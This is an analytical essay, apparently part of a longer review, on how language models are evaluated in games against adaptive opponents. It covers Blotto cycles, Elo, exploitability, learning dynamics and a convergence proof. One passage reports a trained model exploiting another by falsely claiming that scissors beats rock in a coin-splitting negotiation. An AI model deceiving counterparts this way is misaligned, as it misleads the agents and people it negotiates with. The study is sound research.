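Researchers could have little evidence on whether language models can cope with changing opponents without the models being bad at it, and the reverse is also possible. People who doubt the models' ability often conflate the two claims. Experiments would be just as scarce if the models were excellent, and a model that loses to an adaptive opponent may be playing a game in which no player has a safe move.

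Few experiments use opponents that revise the rule they play by. Many opponents in the earlier experiments reacted to the model's moves, including the employer in the inspection game and the learning programs in the pricing markets, but each followed a rule that its designers had fixed in advance.

### No fixed answer key

In Nim, a grader can mark a move right or wrong without knowing anything about the opponent. This isn't possible in Colonel Blotto. In one version of the game, two players each divide six units among three battlefields, and whoever takes more battlefields wins.

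- (3,3,0) beats (2,2,2) by taking the first two battlefields.
- (4,1,1) beats (3,3,0) by taking the first and the third.
- (2,2,2) beats (4,1,1) by taking the second and the third.

This is cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors. The best of the three plans depends on the opponents. The table shows each plan's wins minus losses against two groups of ten opponents.

| Plan | Five play (2,2,2), three (4,1,1), two (3,3,0) | Five play (3,3,0), three (2,2,2), two (4,1,1) |
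|---|---|---|
| (3,3,0) | +2 | +1 |
| (2,2,2) | +1 | −3 |
| (4,1,1) | −3 | +2 |

The worst plan in the first field is the best in the second, although no plan has changed.

An Elo rating can't represent this loop because, as *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) points out, a single scale forces players into one order. If each of the three plans plays one match against each of the others, they all finish with one win and one loss, and so get the same rating. The Elo formula then predicts an even chance in every match, although every result is certain.

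Loops this clean may be rare in practice. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo often predicted the results of real games better than more complex methods did, even when the games broke its assumptions. It also found that the ranking can be inconsistent, depending on which players face each other. A ranking is therefore still useful, but it is worth checking against different sets of opponents.

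Repeating the same matches can show that luck didn't decide a ranking, but not what would happen if a new kind of opponent joined. In *CodeClash* (2025), for example, models compete over 15 rounds by submitting code. When the researchers randomly resampled the results, the order of any two models stayed the same more than 98% of the time.

In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) tried to balance the set of opponents by having each of ten models play 22 games against the other nine. No model was best at everything, and Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest and weakest overall, came first in three games. One of these was the minority game, in which the less popular choice wins. A weak model may do well there simply because its habits differ from those of the other models.

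Another solution is to keep the opponents fixed. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates AI-written players in 12 games against fixed pools of opponents with constant ratings. This makes scores from different months comparable, but it also removes the changing strategies. The agents get feedback from the full pool while they improve their players, so the results don't measure how those players would do against unfamiliar opponents, as the paper acknowledges.

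### Exploitability, and where it stops being computable

Exploitability avoids the problem of choosing a field, because it assumes the worst possible opponent. In a two-player, zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy $\sigma$ is

$$e(\sigma) = \max_{\tau}\, u(\tau, \sigma) - v,$$

where $u(\tau,\sigma)$ is what an opponent earns on average by playing $\tau$ against $\sigma$, and $v$ is what that opponent would earn if both sides played the equilibrium. In the six-unit game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0.

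A player who always chooses (2,2,2) has an exploitability of 1, because (3,3,0) wins every time. Choosing at random among (2,2,2), (4,1,1) and (3,3,0) only lowers this to two-thirds, because an opponent who always plays (0,3,3) beats the first two plans and draws with the third.

Finding that opponent requires checking only 28 possible plans. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) plots exploitability for a slightly larger version with ten coins and three fields, which has 66 possible plans. Dagaev and colleagues ran nine-state tournaments in which a player can divide all 100 trips among the states in about 350 billion ways.

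Strategies are harder to test in repeated games, because a strategy must specify what the player does after every possible history. In the six-unit game, there are 784 possible histories after one round and 614,656 after two. A researcher can estimate a model's strategy in a one-shot game by running the same prompt many times, but can't do that for each of more than 600,000 histories. In Blood on the Clocktower, a move can be any sentence, so researchers can't list all the possible moves.

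Researchers can still train an attacker against a player and measure how much it wins. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this with Solly, a program (not a language model) that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself. Attackers trained against an early version of Solly won about 1 unit per round, and those trained against later versions won about 0.25. These figures are lower limits on how much Solly could lose, since a better attacker might find a weakness that these missed.

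*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models. In its game, two players split coins over several rounds. Each round, both draw a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then propose a split. They earn the most in total if they report their hands honestly and give the coins to whoever values them more.

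A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained against GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights stayed frozen. After about 50 training steps, it was earning more than its much larger opponent. One of its tactics was to claim falsely that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single training run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both targets ran at low reasoning effort, which may matter a great deal when the deception is a false statement about the rules of rock-paper-scissors.

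This is good evidence that those models can be exploited in that setting. It is weaker evidence about whether they can adapt, because the attacker could practise on the target for many games, while the target started each game from scratch.

Exploitability is also harder to define when the game isn't zero-sum, as Piche and colleagues note. In such games, an opponent's gain isn't necessarily the player's loss. For example, the best response to a tit-for-tat player is usually to cooperate, which makes both players better off.

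### Short matches and old models

The number of pairings rises quickly as models are added, from 45 in a round-robin among ten models to 190 among twenty. He et al. ran 4,588 games in total, but in the two-player and two-team games each model met each opponent only six times. Six games are enough for a rating but far too few to study how one model adjusts to another. Running more games can also be expensive, as with Patel's games of Blood on the Clocktower, which cost about $52 each.

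To save money, researchers shorten the matches. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live arena for language models, a Blotto match lasts nine rounds and a three-player prisoner's dilemma lasts five. A Blotto player who needs three rounds to spot a pattern has six left to use it. If the opponent changes strategy halfway through, the match is nearly over before the player can respond. Researchers can run longer matches in simple games with cheap models, but these are seldom the models people most want to know about.

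Publication adds a further delay. *MINDGAMES* appeared in May 2026, but its example game dates from August 2025. The strongest entrant in *SocialGym*, published in August 2026, was GPT-5-mini, then a year old. A late result on a fixed test still describes the model that took it, but a late ranking among rivals is less useful because most of the rivals are also out of use by then.

### Learning against a learner

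The player faces a different problem. Suppose A and B play the six-unit game using only the three plans in the loop, and each chooses the best response to the other's previous move.

| Round | A plays | B plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,2,2) | (3,3,0) | B |
| 2 | (4,1,1) | (3,3,0) | A |
| 3 | (4,1,1) | (2,2,2) | B |
| 4 | (3,3,0) | (2,2,2) | A |
| 5 | (3,3,0) | (4,1,1) | B |
| 6 | (2,2,2) | (4,1,1) | A |

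In round 7 the players are back where they started. Both remember correctly and respond perfectly to what they remember, but each wins only half the time because the other is changing too. A could do better by working out B's *rule*, which is to play whatever beats A's last move. A could then predict B's next move and win every round until B noticed and changed the rule.

More data doesn't necessarily help, because the opponent may have changed strategy since the older rounds. Suppose an opponent plays (2,2,2) for 50 rounds and then switches permanently to (4,1,1). A player who weighs the whole history equally keeps answering with (3,3,0) and loses 25 rounds in a row before changing. A player who looks at only the last ten rounds loses four, but can't detect any pattern longer than ten rounds and is easily misled by a few random moves.

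A person who plays a game for a month gets better at it, but a language model in ordinary use has fixed weights (the numbers set during training), so it can adapt only through its context, the text it works from. The experimenter decides what that text contains. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compares prompts that list only a model's own past moves with prompts that list everyone's. The fuller record gives a model more to adapt to but also more to process, so a failure to adapt can come from the prompt as well as from the model.

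A model can carry lessons from one game to the next if it writes them down. He et al. had GPT-5-mini play ten games against itself, read the records, and write a strategy playbook to use later. In Werewolf, the playbook raised its win rate as a werewolf from 37% to 67%. In two other hidden-role games it changed little, and further rounds of practice and rewriting didn't improve on the first playbook. Another playbook, which GPT-5-mini wrote from the rules alone and then revised twice, cut its werewolf win rate to 18%. All of these games were against copies of GPT-5-mini without a playbook, so the Werewolf gain shows only that the model improved against that opponent.

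Training can change a model's weights between games, but the other player is learning too, so its strategy also changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever earned a high reward, treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. When Piche and colleagues used it to train models from several families, the models ended up playing greedily in all three of the study's games.

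They then used Advantage Alignment, a training method that takes the other player's interests into account. The resulting models mostly cooperated with cooperators and punished greed. Against greedy opponents in the coin game, they earned 26 points per round to their opponents' 30. Models trained to maximise the joint total earned 17.5 against such opponents, who took 50.6. A new attacker trained against the Advantage Alignment models learned to cooperate with them rather than exploit them. However, two of the eight training runs still produced greedy models, and the method failed on a model from another family.

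Only one of these studies, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), directly tests what a model does when an opponent changes strategy partway through a game. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent switched from one classic strategy to another. In the results table, the best model recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. These would be the most relevant figures in this area if they were reliable, but the study had only ten human participants, the description of the experiment doesn't name the model, and the table also gives recovery times for opponents who never switched. The abstract says that models rival or surpass people at adapting, while the introduction says they are worse.

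The evidence that models handle changing strategies badly is therefore limited to a few results, such as GPT-OSS-120B's decline over long games of rock-paper-scissors. GPT-5 did better than people in that game, but each opponent followed a single rule throughout.

### Practising against simulated opponents

One way to handle an unknown opponent is to prepare for many possible opponents. Kempinski and colleagues had Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, try this in several games, including a small Blotto game with 45 possible plans. They first asked the model for a move many times and treated the answers as a mixed strategy. In this direct play, the model chose almost at random, with a slight preference for bad plans. Its two favourite plans each left two of the three battlefields empty, so they could at best draw.

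Next, they had the model build better strategies in levels. At each level, a program repeatedly prompted the model for a response to what the opponent was likely to play. The program scored the suggestions by simulating games and turned the highest-scoring ones into the next level's strategy. A second method skipped the scoring and added the model's most common suggestion to a growing collection. The table shows the reported exploitability of three variants. The scales differ between games, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

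| Each new level responds to | Colonel Blotto | Tennis coach | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous level only | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| An even mix of all earlier levels | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| The equilibrium among the plans found so far | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.059 |

(In the tennis game, two coaches each choose the order in which their four players compete. In the auction, everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize.)

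The first variant most resembles level-k reasoning and is the most exploitable in every column. In Blotto it went round a three-step loop like the one above. Each level beat the previous one and often lost to the one two levels back. Responding to the whole history breaks the loop, because a plan that beats only the latest strategy no longer scores well.

Direct play had low exploitability in Blotto, although Kempinski and colleagues introduce it as easily exploitable. Its moves were nearly random, which left an opponent little to exploit. The even-mix method had lowered exploitability further by about the seventh level. The improvement in winning was clearer, as all three variants did at least as well as direct play in Blotto at every level.

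It is uncertain how much of this is the model's own reasoning. In the first two variants, a program that knew the rules scored the model's suggestions and discarded the bad ones. The researchers also prove that a simplified version of the third variant reaches a Nash equilibrium, but the proof requires only that the model could eventually suggest any plan, a condition that a random number generator would also satisfy. The method produces a strategy that is hard to exploit, but because all the work happens before the match starts, the strategy does not adjust to the opponent.

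### A proof that play can settle down

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, play settles even when each player keeps learning about the others. The result extends a line of work in economics that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer began in 1993.

An opponent's moves may change every round, but a player can treat the rule that produces them as the thing to learn. If the opponent has had a fixed way of learning and choosing since the start, a single rule describes what it will do after any history, including how it will react to new evidence. A language model fits this description quite well, as long as nobody changes its weights, settings or instructions.

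Kang's players hold a list of rules that the opponent might be following, with a probability for each. They update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, pick one rule at random according to the probabilities, and best respond to it over the whole future of the game. Responding to a single guess is a little worse than weighing all the possibilities. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the chance that two independent guesses would differ:

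$$D = 1 - \sum_g p(g)^2,$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of rule $g$. A player who is 90% sure of one rule and gives another the remaining 10% loses at most 0.18. At 99%, the limit is about 0.02.

The proof relies on an older theorem, which guarantees that a player's forecasts of future play become accurate if the player gave some probability to what actually happens. A response that is nearly best against an accurate forecast is also nearly best against the real opponent. When this holds for every player, their play from then on is close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The players don't have to identify each other's rules exactly. Someone who always cooperates can't tell tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, but doesn't need to, because the two behave identically as long as cooperation lasts.

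The conditions are demanding:

- The game repeats forever with the same rules, and everyone sees every move.
- The list of possible rules is finite and includes the one the opponent really follows. (Economists call this kind of requirement a grain of truth.)
- The evidence eventually rules out every wrong rule that would call for a different response.
- The game is outside a class in which, roughly, any predictable player does badly.

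The last condition excludes rock-paper-scissors and, by Kang's definition, the six-unit Blotto game, where every plan loses to some other plan. So the guarantee doesn't cover the games in which changing strategies cause the most trouble.

Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes and a game about sales promotions. Each game was run 20 times. Every run lasted at least 200 rounds, and after that each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. The table covers rounds 190 to 200. For the last two columns, the prompt described a particular pattern of cooperation and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it.

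| Procedure | Any equilibrium | The suggested cooperation | The same, with payoffs not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a move directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then choose | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer the opponent's rule, then plan ahead | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first column is an easy test because mutual defection and mutual cooperation both count in the prisoner's dilemma. The second is more informative because a player who looks only one round ahead will defect, so sustained cooperation requires planning over more rounds. This need for longer planning also limits the predict-first prompt that Akata and colleagues tried on GPT-4.

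The experiment gives weaker support to Kang's broader claim that off-the-shelf reasoning models will reach equilibrium by themselves. Kang switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning, so none of the three procedures shows how the model would play with it on. In the third procedure, the model only had to pick the opponent's rule from a list, and a program worked out the response by simulating the game. Both players were copies of one model with the same list and the same hint, which makes the grain-of-truth condition much easier to satisfy than it would be between unrelated agents. Kang describes the cooperation test as supplying favourable beliefs and checking whether the agent can act on them.

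Some evidence also goes against the premise that models form accurate beliefs. The research Kang cites on models updating like Bayesians concerns stationary settings, where what is being learned doesn't change. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, GPT-5.4 was poor at inferring an adaptive opponent's beliefs.

### When the rules or the players change

Bayesian learning can fail when Kang's conditions don't hold. Suppose a player's list of possible opponent strategies contains only "always cooperates" and "always defects", and the opponent cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects. The first round rules out "always defects", and round 101 rules out "always cooperates". Bayes' rule can then no longer update the player's beliefs, because the player gave the opponent's actual sequence of moves a probability of zero. A longer list helps only if it includes a strategy that changes in the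 right way.

The same thing can happen if a company replaces the model behind its pricing agent or edits the agent's instructions. The seller looks the same to a competitor, but the rule behind its prices is new, and the record of its past behaviour may be misleading. A competitor who has become almost certain about the old rule will also be slow to give it up. If a third seller enters the market, even an accurate picture of the first two may become outdated, because both will now be reacting to the new seller.

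Changes to the rules of the game are a separate difficulty. Kang extends the proof to players who don't know their own payoffs and have to learn them from noisy results, but the true average payoffs still have to stay constant. If a new tax or cost changes what each outcome is worth, players can no longer rely on earlier results to estimate their payoffs.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that play will *eventually* come close to equilibrium, with no limit on how long that takes. Kang measured success after 190 rounds, while a Blotto match in *MINDGAMES* ends after nine. If opponents change faster than a player can learn about them, the player never leaves the early phase, which the proof doesn't cover.
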